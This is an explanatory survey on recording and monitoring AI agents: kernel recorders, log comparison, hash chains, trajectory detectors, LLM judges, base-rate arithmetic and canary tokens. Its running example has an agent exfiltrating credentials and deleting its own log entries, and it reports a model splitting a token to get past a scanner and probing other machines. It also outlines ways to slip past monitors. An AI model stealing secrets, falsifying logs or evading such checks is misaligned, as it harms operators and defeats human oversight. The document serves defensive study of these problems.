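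These recorders slow the agent only a little. AgentSight added 0.4% to 4.9% to the running time of three coding tasks, and AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8.0%. Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% in an artificial test that ran file and program operations in rapid succession. The coding tasks took less than three minutes each, and the researchers repeated them only three to five times, so differences of a percentage point or two may be noise. Even an 8% slowdown seems acceptable for an agent that handles credentials.

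Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel is sound and the agent has no kernel-level privileges. An agent running under an ordinary user account cannot detach the recorder. With administrator rights it probably could, and some operators grant those rights so that the agent can install software. The recorder should therefore send its entries to another machine as it makes them.

A recorder on the network, such as a company firewall, is outside the computer and would record a transmission to 203.0.113.9 at step 230. The firewall usually could not identify the program responsible, and if the agent had encrypted the connection, it could not show what was sent. Outside services also keep records that the agent cannot reach, such as a decoy key issuer's log of attempts to use the key.

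### Comparing two records of the same run

Two records of a run are more useful than one if different parties wrote them. Suppose the harness in the build repair keeps its log in the developer's account, and the command at step 230 uploads the file and then deletes the entries about itself. Meanwhile, a kernel recorder has been sending its own entries to another machine. The two records would look like this:

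| Time | Harness log | Kernel recorder |
|---|---|---|
| 10:45:33 | copy key lines to `/tmp/check.txt` | read `credentials.env`; wrote `/tmp/check.txt` |
| 10:54:22 | run one group of tests | started the test program |
| 10:54:50 | no entry | sent 312 bytes to 203.0.113.9 |
| 10:54:51 | no entry | a program other than the harness changed the harness log |
| 10:55:11 | edit the list of libraries | wrote the list of libraries |

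The attempt to hide the upload has made it easier to find, because the missing entry at 10:54:50 is a signal even if nobody knows what the 312 bytes contained.

A reviewer should compare the records in both directions. An effect with no matching tool call suggests that the harness log is missing an entry. If a tool call has no matching effect, that suggests the log contains something that never happened, for example when it lists a group of tests but the kernel recorder shows no test program starting. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) formally requires the observed effects of a run to correspond one to one with the actions that the log lists as approved and executed.

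Dai and colleagues tested the idea with a recorder outside the harness that logged model traffic, the programs started and the files changed. They removed, rewrote or invented one item in each harness record they altered, then compared the records mechanically with the recorder's logs. On 84 runs for which they had fixed all the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented material flagged none of the 84 clean records. AI models that read only the harness record did much worse, and the best of them noticed about half of the alterations in an earlier set.

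On another set of runs, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations. It also flagged 37 of 115 clean records at first, but only one after the researchers added more exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. No run lasted more than seven minutes, and the researchers made the alterations themselves, so the experiment shows that comparison can expose tampering but does not measure how often agents tamper.

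The results also depend on what the outside recorder covers. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result as the harness log. The record of programs revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it included the test program's exit code, which signalled failure.

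Many mismatches will have innocent causes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues leave the question open until another record shows who sent it. In Dai and colleagues' data, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent. An operator whose harness had a bug like SWE-agent's would have to fix it before mismatches meant much.

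Comparing the records also can't reveal an improper action that both contain. If the agent had left the harness log alone, the two records would have agreed about step 230. They would also have agreed if the agent had hidden the upload in a build script. Builds often contact many servers to download libraries, so the tool call that started the build would appear to account for one more connection. A reviewer would then have to notice the unfamiliar address.

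### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. It protects a record only if the agent's account cannot override the rule, as with a cloud storage service that locks each file for a set period. A hash chain works differently, because it reveals changes without preventing them. A hash is a fingerprint of some data, and in a chain each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well as the new event:

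*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)*

Here *eₙ* is the new event, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous entry's hash, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. To check the log, a verifier recomputes every hash from the first entry and compares the results with the stored values.

If someone edits record 577 of the build repair, replacing 203.0.113.9 with the address of an ordinary download server, the record's recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so those fail too. Deleting record 577 also breaks the chain, because record 578 contains the missing record's hash. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

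Someone who can write to the whole log can defeat a plain hash chain in two ways. Because the hash function is public, they can edit record 577 and quickly recompute all the later hashes. They can also cut off the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that every opening portion of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like a log of a shorter run.

Both tricks fail if another party holds a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. If the recorder sends these out at the start of every minute, an agent would have ten seconds to rewrite the entry for the 10:54:50 upload. Once the 10:55:00 copy was sent, the other party could detect any change to that entry. *aiAuthZ* provides the latest hash for this purpose. Its hashes cover fingerprints of sensitive content instead of the content itself, so an operator can erase old text for privacy without breaking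 the chain.

If a hash chain matches an outside copy of its latest hash, nobody has altered the entries it covers, but the recorder may still have missed events. A missed event has no entry, hash or sequence number, so it leaves no gap in the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

Dai and colleagues showed the problem by giving a harness a hash chain and making the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but comparison with the outside record revealed the falsification each time.

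Zhao and colleagues prove the general point by comparing two runs with identical logs, including the hashes and signatures. In one, the agent does only what the log records. In the other, it also uploads the credentials and leaves that out of the log. Any test that reads only the log must return the same result for both runs. "No violation" would be wrong for the second run and "violation" would be wrong for the first, so the only sound result is that the log is not enough to determine whether a violation occurred.

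Proving misbehaviour is easier than ruling it out. One authenticated upload is enough to show a violation if a complete list of the agent's permissions does not include it. To show that no violation occurred, an investigator needs an independent record that would have captured any violation.

### When isolation shuts out the monitoring

Operators often confine an agent to limit the damage it can do, but confinement can also keep the recorder out. Anthropic met this problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel and file system) on the user's desktop and could reach only the folders the user had connected.

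The virtual machine also prevented customers' endpoint detection and response software, which companies install on staff computers to watch for attacks, from monitoring activity inside it. The virtual machine appeared to that software as one opaque program, and according to Anthropic, security teams asked why. A kernel recorder on the desktop would also miss the system calls made inside, because they go to the virtual machine's own kernel. Anthropic's first remedy was to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admitted was "not the same as live monitoring".

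Anthropic has since moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine, mainly so that a startup failure would not make the product unusable. Shell commands and code Claude writes still run inside it, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* confirms that endpoint software cannot inspect them, by design. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a real-time stream, now available to customers, that includes every tool call and whether the user approved it. In current versions the stream leaves out prompt text and tool inputs unless an administrator turns them on, so its defaults have the same gap as OpenTelemetry's.

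The stream removes most of the delay, but it comes from Anthropic's own software, so it is still the harness's record. The customer has no independent record from inside the virtual machine to compare it with. The isolation makes the harness's record somewhat more trustworthy, because a command running inside the virtual machine cannot easily tamper with software outside it.

A customer can still record the virtual machine's network traffic from outside, which would capture the transmission at step 230. A recorder in the virtual machine's own kernel would add the file read at step 212, but an agent that gained administrator rights there could switch it off. For an agent that handles credentials, it would be reasonable to use both, and to trust the network record if the two conflicted about whether data had left the machine.

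## Detecting misbehaviour from the whole sequence of actions

Even if a company has a complete record of the build repair, from a recorder that the agent could not alter, somebody still has to notice steps 212 and 230 among the other 398. People cannot read every run, so researchers have built detectors, programs that read a trajectory and decide whether to raise an alarm. Many of these score above 90% in published tests, but the scores are a poor guide to how well a detector would find stolen credentials, partly because most tests measure something other than misbehaviour and partly because misbehaviour is probably rare.

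### Anomalies, errors and misbehaviour

An anomaly is a run that differs from what is usual or expected. It need not contain an error (authorised work done badly) or misbehaviour. If the build agent ran the tests in an odd order, the run would be only an anomaly. If the company's agents opened the credentials file in most repairs, step 212 would still be misbehaviour but not an anomaly, and a detector trained on those repairs would treat it as normal.

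Most studies label anomalies or errors. Pathak and colleagues, for example, count a run as anomalous if it calls any agent or tool more than once. The build agent uses its command line hundreds of times, so every repair it made would count as anomalous. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels failed tasks, wasted steps and agents that carry on when they should have stopped. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) used GPT-5 to insert steps that did not belong, such as a harmless search for new apps in the middle of a phone company's customer-service task.

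The labels in two other studies come closer to misbehaviour. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) labels departures from an agent's usual workflow. Some of these result from attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's reply, but others are mistakes, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) includes cases where an agent refunds the correct amount and the customer is happy, but the agent skipped the required eligibility check.

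### Comparing a run with normal runs

One approach is to build a profile of normal runs and flag anything that doesn't fit it. TraceAegis does this using a gateway's log of the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, so it doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning.

One of TraceAegis's test cases is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent looks up a list of symptom keywords, requests recommended departments, and then fetches each department's checklist. TraceAegis uses past runs to work out which tools depend on which. It places the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools on the same level because the agent calls them in either order. It then splits each run into short units, such as "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics", and a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred. For orthopaedics, these might be knee pain or arm pain.

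TraceAegis splits a new run into units the same way. A unit that never occurred in the past runs raises an alarm. If every unit is familiar, a language model compares the conditions with the profile, so sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department also raises an alarm.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on a simulated purchasing agent for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (the share of abnormal runs that the detector flags) into a number between 0 and 1. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, F1 was 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. Their figures imply false alarms on about 3%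 and 7% of normal runs, respectively.

For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of the five language models tested. It did worse on familiar sequences with the wrong content, missing 20 of 150 with the best models and 86 with the weakest. An attacker who knew the usual workflow would presumably try to stay within it.

TraceAegis also flagged 132 of 140 altered sequences in a technology company's internal attack exercise, but Liu and colleagues do not give the number of false alarms. The target agent follows five stages in a fixed order to find vulnerabilities in code. In one attack, a hidden payload in a public repository's configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings.

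These agents are much simpler than a coding agent. The normal clinic runs averaged about five tool calls and the purchasing runs nine, and both followed a set workflow. The build repair has 399 tool calls, most of them through one command-line tool. A profile built from tool names would mostly show that tool repeated. Using full commands instead wouldn't solve the problem, because almost every repair would include commands that weren't in the profile. Profiles therefore look promising for agents that do one narrow job, but much less so for general ones.

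Advani's Trajectory Guard uses a neural network in place of an explicit profile. It first converts the text of each step into a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning. Advani tried three standard detectors of the simplest kind, which average these lists over the whole run and look for unusual averages. The best reached an F1 of only 0.69, because one odd step barely changes the average.

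Trajectory Guard reads the steps in order and compresses them into a summary of 128 numbers. Advani trained it on 5,752 normal runs with two objectives. The first was to place each run's summary close to a summary of its task and away from other runs. The second was to reconstruct the sequence of steps from the 128 numbers. A run that does not suit its task should then have a summary far from the task's, and a run whose steps do not belong together should be hard to reconstruct. Training with only one objective gave an F1 of 0.82 or 0.75, depending on the objective, compared with 0.92 for both.

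Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.88 on one source of data and 0.94 on the other, using roughly balanced sets of normal and altered runs. A check took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while three language models that Advani used as judges through online services took 557 to 735 milliseconds. The most accurate of those judges had a slightly better F1, at 0.95, so Trajectory Guard's advantage is speed, which matters if an operator wants to check an agent after every few steps.

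Advani also reports recall of 86% on 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% on 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither set contained any normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both. These figures mean little without a false-alarm rate from the same source.

Trajectory Guard performs worse on longer runs. Its F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more. Advani attributes this to the fixed size of the summary, which uses the same 128 numbers for a long run as for a short one. A run of 400 steps is far longer than any in the test.

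### Learning from examples of faults

An operator who has examples of bad runs can train a detector to tell them from good ones. Pathak and colleagues collected runs from two multi-agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. They reduced each trace to 16 features, including the number of steps, the number of different steps, the tokens used, the time taken and the length of the prompts, and trained ordinary classifiers on these features.

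XGBoost performed best, with 98% accuracy for the stock-market assistant and 95% for the research assistant. It combines many small decision trees and learns from labelled examples of both normal runs and failures. SVDD, which learns only from normal runs and draws a boundary around them, reached 96% and 90%. The small difference is encouraging because normal runs are far easier to collect than labelled failures.

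The high accuracy is less impressive given the labels. Pathak and colleagues label any repeated call as a fault, so a classifier can infer many of the labels by comparing the number of steps with the number of different steps. The number of tools called and the number of steps were among the features that mattered most.

The runs that the classifiers missed are more relevant to silent misbehaviour. XGBoost missed 13 of 438 anomalous runs in the stock-market test, and SVDD missed the same 13 plus three more. According to Pathak and colleagues, the missed runs tended to be short ones in which the agent took a wrong path without looping or causing an error, so all their features looked normal. The build repair would look normal too, just as its cost looked normal in the request log.

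A classifier of this type also doesn't show a reviewer which step went wrong. TrajAD trains a language model to identify the faulty step as well as flag the run. To get enough examples, Liu and colleagues took successful runs, inserted a fault at a step they chose, and had another language model continue each run as though the fault had really happened. This produced 63,484 runs, half of them normal. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the fault's location in 94.5% of cases.

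TrajAD reached an F1 of about 0.82, averaged over normal and faulty runs. It named the right step and gave a roughly correct description of the fault in 54% of cases, while untrained models of similar size did so in less than 10%. The test required a description because models could often guess the step number without identifying the fault. When Liu and colleagues left one type of task out of training, F1 on that type hardly changed, but the share of faults located correctly fell from 53% to 38%.

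Even an approximate location of the fault would save a reviewer a lot of reading in a 400-step run. Liu and colleagues would instead have the harness use the location to return the agent to the point before the fault and let it try again. This works for a wasted step or a wrong calculation, but not for step 230, which the harness cannot undo.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also judge a trajectory with no special training. Unlike a profile of past runs, it can in principle take into account what the user asked for, which determines whether an action was authorised.

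Mohammadi's experiment shows how much a judge's verdict depends on what it reads. The agent works at a simulated customer-support desk, where it has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue a refund and reply. Mohammadi wrote a script that always does this correctly, then changed one step at a time to create faults. Every faulty run therefore has a matching correct run, and four of the six types of fault leave the final reply unchanged.

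One judge received only the customer's request and the agent's reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in those four types, and it flagged the correct twins at exactly the same rate because it had received the same text for both. To expose this problem, Mohammadi proposes taking the share of faulty runs a judge flags and subtracting the share of their twins it flags, which gives zero for this judge.

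When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instruction mattered as well as the steps. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the difference between the rates at which it flagged faulty and correct runs fell from 1.00 to 0.69. A smaller model told to check each step had 99% recall but was useless as a detector, because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including correct ones.

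The judge that checked each step often missed faults that added an invented promise to the reply, for example that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. Of four such sentences, the judge caught one every time and the other three once in 42 attempts. Running the judge three times and taking a majority vote tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the judge usually repeated its mistakes.

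The judge also did worse on faults that Mohammadi had not planted. When a language model ran the support desk for 60 cases, automatic rules found 13 faulty runs, and the judge flagged only six of them. It also flagged four of the 47 runs in which the rules found no fault. The sample is small and the rules cannot detect every fault, but the result suggests that planted faults make detection look easier than it is.

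*BabelJudge* (2026) lists other weaknesses to test for in judges that compare two trajectories. Such a judge may prefer the longer trajectory, overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or overlook wrong arguments in a call to a real one. Overlooking arguments would be especially damaging with a coding agent, since most of its calls go to the same tool and differ only in their arguments. A judge also reads whatever the agent read, so a web page that tricked the agent could contain a second message meant to trick the judge.

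A judge's findings are useful only if they lead to an alarm. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated conversations to test a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic pass/fail gate caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch, and none of the 23 defects that human reviewers confirmed in another batch of 100 conversations. The worst misses involved several turns, as when the agent lost track of which order the customer was confirming.

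The judge had detected many of these problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the shopping cart or confirmation step. But its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed nearly all of them under brand voice. The gate did not use the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. These were errors rather than misbehaviour, but a security team could easily make the same mistake by giving a judge a form with no category for unauthorised actions.

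OpenAI now uses trajectory monitoring on a long-running model inside the company. In an incident OpenAI described in July 2026, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked its command because it contained an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the complete token. It also wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner, and a monitor that read the whole run would have easily detected the evasion.

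The new monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Pausing can also prevent some misbehaviour, since an alarm at step 212 would come before the transmission at step 230.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and that every miss was of low severity, but it gives no figures for recall or false alarms. In one of these misses, the model connected to its user's other machines and tried but failed to connect to other employees' machines, with no good reason for either. Many security teams would want an alarm for that. OpenAI also says it is still tuning the system to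 reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently common enough to be a nuisance.

### Leaks spread over many turns

Some leaks are so gradual that no single step contains anything worth flagging. For example, an attacker might persuade an agent to begin each reply with the next character of a 40-character access key. A filter that searches each reply for keys would miss the theft even if it recognised keys perfectly, because it checks each reply separately and each contains only one character of the key.

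NIMBUS, a monitor described by Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, keeps a running total instead. After each turn, a small trained network compares the agent's reply with the real secret and with 16 other secrets, and divides its confidence among the 17. If the reply has nothing to do with the secret, the network can only guess, and the real secret gets about one seventeenth. If *pₜ* is the share that the real secret gets at turn *t*, the score for that turn, in bits, is:

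*sₜ = log₂(17 × pₜ)*

Each turn's score ranges from log₂(1), or zero, for a pure guess to log₂(17), or about 4.09 bits, for complete confidence. NIMBUS adds up the scores and compares the total with a budget, which was 10 bits in the main test. It removes suspicious text from the reply when the total reaches 90% of the budget and blocks the reply at 100%.

The ceiling means that NIMBUS cannot react to a single large leak. If the agent pasted all 40 characters into one reply, the score would still be at most 4.09 bits. Two turns at that maximum total 8.2 bits, so reaching the budget takes at least three. Chauhan and Revankar leave sudden leaks to other checks, including decoy credentials placed in the model's input. They also warn that the score is a lower-bound estimate of the leaked information, so staying within the budget doesn't guarantee that little has leaked.

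The researchers tested NIMBUS on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight turns that leaked something. It detected 90% of the conversations, typically around the ninth turn, with no false blocks. A safety classifier that judged each turn separately detected 12%, and a search for the exact secret detected none. With only 50 conversations, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, and the researchers wrote the conversations themselves. In the conversations NIMBUS missed, the leaks came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the threshold. An attacker could also reset the total to zero by starting a new session.

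NIMBUS would miss the build repair for a more basic reason. It scores only the agent's written replies, but step 230 sends the credentials through a tool call. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend applying the same accounting to the arguments of tool calls. Over long runs, small errors would then add up along with small leaks. An average error of 0.025 bits per step would use up the whole budget over 400 steps, even without a leak.

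The same researchers also built CIFT, a detector that examines the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Just before the model generates its first word, CIFT compares these numbers with those that harmless prompts produce. An attacker therefore gains nothing by encoding the secret in the output. On prompts it had not trained on, CIFT achieved an F1 of 0.99, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless prompts. Chauhan and Revankar caution that they knew where the credentials were in each prompt. CIFT also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that use a model through an online service generally do not have.

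### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

All these tests contain far more bad runs than real use probably does. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs and ten involve misbehaviour, a base rate of 0.01%. Its detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it flags 5% of harmless runs. It catches nine of the ten bad runs. It also flags 5% of the 99,990 harmless ones, which is about 5,000. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is then:

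*precision = 9 ÷ (9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.18%*

A reviewer would have to read about 556 flagged runs for each real case. At ten minutes per run, which is optimistic for 400 steps, reviewing all the alarms would take 835 hours, or about five months of one person's work.

On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad runs, this detector would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92, the same overall F1 as Trajectory Guard. Trajectory Guard's published figures also imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. This detector's precision falls from 95% to 0.18% only because misbehaviour is rarer than in that test set.

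The base rate of 0.01% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. If 1% of runs were bad, the same detector would produce 900 true alarms and 4,950 false ones, a precision of 15%. That precision might be tolerable, but misbehaviour at that rate would be a more serious problem for a company than the false alarms.

The next table keeps recall at 0.9 and the base rate at ten in 100,000, and changes only the false-positive rate.

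| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Precision | Review time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 9 | 0.18% | 835 hours |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 3 hours |

Review becomes feasible at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, because one person could then check all the alarms in two or three days. More than nine in ten alarms would still be false. For about half to be true, the rate would have to be roughly 0.01%, 500 times lower than 5%.

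Even showing that a detector is this good is hard. As a rule of thumb, demonstrating a false-positive rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. Advani tested on 1,000 normal runs and Mohammadi on 100. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty, precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. If only 0.01% were faulty, the lower end would be about 0.2%.

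Checking a run repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor reads the build repair after each of its 400 steps and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%, assuming the checks are independent. Checks of the same run are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. Even so, a false-positive rate per step is not comparable with one per run, and a monitor that can pause an agent after any step needs a much lower rate at each check than one that checks only once per run.

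An operator can also infer almost nothing from the number of alarms about how much misbehaviour there is. Zhang and colleagues discuss a standard correction, which subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of runs flagged, then divides by recall minus the false-positive rate. In the company's case, this would give the right answer on average, but chance alone would make the number of false alarms vary by about 70 in either direction, far more than the nine true alarms. For the food-ordering gate, which flagged nothing and had no measurable recall, the formula reduces to zero divided by zero.

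An operator can lower the false-positive rate by raising the detector's alarm threshold. Advani chose Trajectory Guard's threshold to maximise F1 on a balanced set, which is reasonable for comparing methods but produces far too many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. A higher threshold would miss more bad runs, and Advani does not report how many.

Ranking removes the need to choose a threshold. The company could sort all 100,000 runs by score and have a reviewer read the top 100, which fixes the amount of work in advance. If six of the ten bad runs are in the top 100, the reviewer finds one in about every 17 runs. But if the detector gives the nine it caught no higher scores than the 5,000 harmless runs it flagged, the top 100 will contain an average of 0.18 bad runs. Studies of detectors used this way should report how many bad runs appear among the highest scores, because F1 does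 not show that.

A second check can also reduce the reviewer's work. A fast detector could scan all 100,000 runs and pass the 5,009 it flags to a slower, more careful judge. If the judge also has a recall of 0.9 and flags 2% of the harmless runs it receives, about 100 false alarms and eight true ones remain. The reviewer would then read about 108 runs instead of 5,009, and the company would pay for the expensive judge on only 5% of its runs. However, recall would fall to 0.81, because both the detector and the judge must catch a bad run.

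That calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. The judge will often flag the same harmless runs as the first detector. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless runs it received, 1,000 false alarms would remain and precision would still be below 1%. Mohammadi's failed majority vote illustrates how little a repeated check adds when it repeats the same errors.

The second check should therefore use different evidence from the first. In the build repair, the first detector might flag the run because the agent contacted an unfamiliar address, but many harmless repairs also do this when they download a new library. The second check could be a simple rule that compares the fingerprint of any data sent outside the company with the fingerprints of files derived from the credentials. Few harmless repairs would trigger this rule, though it would miss a file that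 had been compressed.

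## What a canary token is and how it is planted for an agent

A canary token is something the operator plants that no task requires, such as a fake access key. The operator watches only the token, so this method doesn't need a description of normal behaviour. Trajectory detectors, by contrast, have to pick out a few bad runs from thousands of harmless ones that look much the same.

The alarm can go off when something reads the decoy, discloses it or uses it. Many security writers call such a decoy a honeytoken. The decoy can be a key, a file, a database row, a web address or a tool.

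### Origin and related decoys

Lance Spitzner, in an article for Symantec (2003), credits the word "honeytoken" to Augusto Paes de Barros, who used it on a mailing list that year. Spitzner says the idea is much older. He had read of map publishers who drew false towns to catch competitors copying their maps, and Cliff Stoll's book *The Cuckoo's Egg* describes planting files to track a German hacker.

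One of Spitzner's examples is a hospital that adds a medical record for a "John F. Kennedy" to its database. Hundreds of staff are allowed to search the database, and rules that separate proper searches from prying are hard to write. But the hospital has no such patient, so nobody has a medical reason to open the record. Spitzner expected honeytokens to be most useful against insiders like these, who already have access. An AI agent is in much the same position. The build agent is allowed to open files in the project, and the developer needs to know whether it keeps to its task.

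Writers use the names of related decoys loosely. TechTarget's *How honey tokens support cyber deception strategies*, for instance, gives "canary trap" as another name for a honey token. The differences are still worth keeping:

| Term | What it is | How it differs from a canary token |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | a whole decoy system, such as a server that exists to attract intruders | a canary token is a single object, usually inside a real system |
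| Canary trap | a slightly different copy of a document for each suspect | it identifies who leaked, and the document may be real |
| Honeyword | a decoy password whose hash sits beside the hash of a user's real one | it shares a record with a real secret, and only an attempt to log in sets it off |
| Watermark | a mark that shows where a copy came from | the marked object has a legitimate use, so opening it is no cause for alarm |

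*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) introduced a login system that stores the hashes of each user's real password and 19 decoys, called honeywords. A thief who steals the file and recovers all 20 passwords must still guess which one is real. If the decoys are as plausible as the real password, the thief has a 19 in 20 chance of picking a decoy and setting off an alarm.

The login system has no record of which password is real. A separate, well-protected machine, the "honeychecker", stores only the position of the real password in each user's list. When somebody enters a password from the list, the login system sends its position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if the position is wrong. A thief who breaks into the honeychecker alone gets the positions but no passwords. Keeping the decoys separate from the record of which ones are decoys matters for agents too.

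### The parts of a token

A working token has five parts. The examples in this table come from a decoy cloud key added to the build repair.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | the object that looks worth taking | an access key labelled as a backup |
| Place | where the operator leaves it | `credentials.env` on the build machine |
| Trigger | the event that raises the alarm | any request to the cloud service made with that key |
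| Alarm channel | the route from the trigger to a person | the cloud provider's activity log, then a monitoring service, then the engineer on call |
| Registry | the list of which token lies where | this key, this file, its owner, the date planted and the date last tested |

Beginners probably neglect the registry most. An alarm that contains only a key's identifier is of little help if nobody remembers where the key was. Grafana Labs, a software company, has planted tens of thousands of canary tokens, and its *Canary tokens* (2025) recommends attaching the owner, environment and location to each one so that they appear in the alarm.

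The agent should also be unable to read the registry, so a separate machine like Juels and Rivest's is a better place for it than the company wiki. Grafana Labs suggests posting common token names and locations on the wiki so that staff don't trigger the tokens by accident. That is sensible if only people read the wiki, but many companies let their agents search it, and an agent that has read the list could avoid every decoy on it.

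The alarm should go to a person or to software that can stop the run. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) uses software, combining decoys with hooks in the process that runs the model. A silent alarm leaves the agent running, which lets investigators observe more but also gives the agent time to do more damage. It therefore suits a test environment better than a machine with real credentials.

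### Reading, disclosure and use

The same decoy key can raise an alarm when something reads it, when it appears in output or a tool call, or when somebody tries to use it.

| Trigger | What it proves | When it could fire in the build repair | Who must be watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | a program opened the decoy | step 212 | the operating system, database or decoy server |
| Disclosed | the decoy's content is in a message, a tool call or outgoing data | step 230 | a harness, gateway or network filter that can read the text |
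| Used | somebody has the exact value and tried it | after step 230 | the service that checks the key |

An alarm that goes off when the decoy file is opened comes early enough to prevent the theft. In the build repair, it would give the operator about nine minutes before the upload. Spitzner proposed a module in the operating system's kernel for this purpose, and the kernel recorders built for agents could also do this. However, opening the decoy is weak evidence of misbehaviour, because a command that searches the whole project for a version number opens every file, including the decoy, and the agent may never have looked at the contents.

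An alarm that fires when a token is disclosed needs a string that occurs nowhere else. Spitzner's article includes a one-line rule that makes a network monitor search all traffic for a fake credit card number. Most traffic is now encrypted, so the search has to happen before encryption, in the harness or a gateway. The search can still miss the token. The upload command at step 230 contains only the file name `/tmp/check.txt`, so searching the tool arguments would not find the key. Searching the 312 uploaded bytes would find it unless the agent had compressed or encoded it.

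Disclosing the token is stronger evidence of misbehaviour than reading it, but disclosure can be innocent. An honest agent might find the decoy and write in its final report that the project contains an exposed key. The alarm should therefore record where the string was going, because a report to the developer and an upload to a stranger call for different responses.

An alarm that fires when someone uses the token comes last, usually after the data has left, but it is the hardest to evade by disguising the data. The agent can compress a planted key, encode it or split it across ten requests, but anyone who wants to use the key must reassemble the original value and present it to the service.

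### Why an alarm on use survives missing logs

A cloud service has to check a key before accepting or refusing a request, and the check leaves a record in an account the agent cannot reach. The record exists even if the harness kept no log or someone later deleted its log.

Grafana Labs had a case of this kind in April 2025, with a human attacker. The intruder exploited a flaw in an automated workflow on GitHub, a site that hosts source code, copied secrets from the company's repositories, and later deleted the workflow runs and other traces. The stolen secrets included decoy keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. To find out which keys worked, the intruder ran a tool called TruffleHog, which sent AWS a request to identify the account each key belonged to. That request, though harmless, triggered the decoy. According to the company, its security team received an alert, identified the entry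 point from the token's location and contained the intrusion within minutes.

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes an operator who stole 53 decoy AWS credentials from a group of fake servers over six days. The operator tried them on Amazon's service for running AI models within ten seconds of each theft. In one case, the attempt came from a machine that had never contacted the fake servers. The use of the stolen key linked that machine to the theft, which the servers' own logs could not have done.

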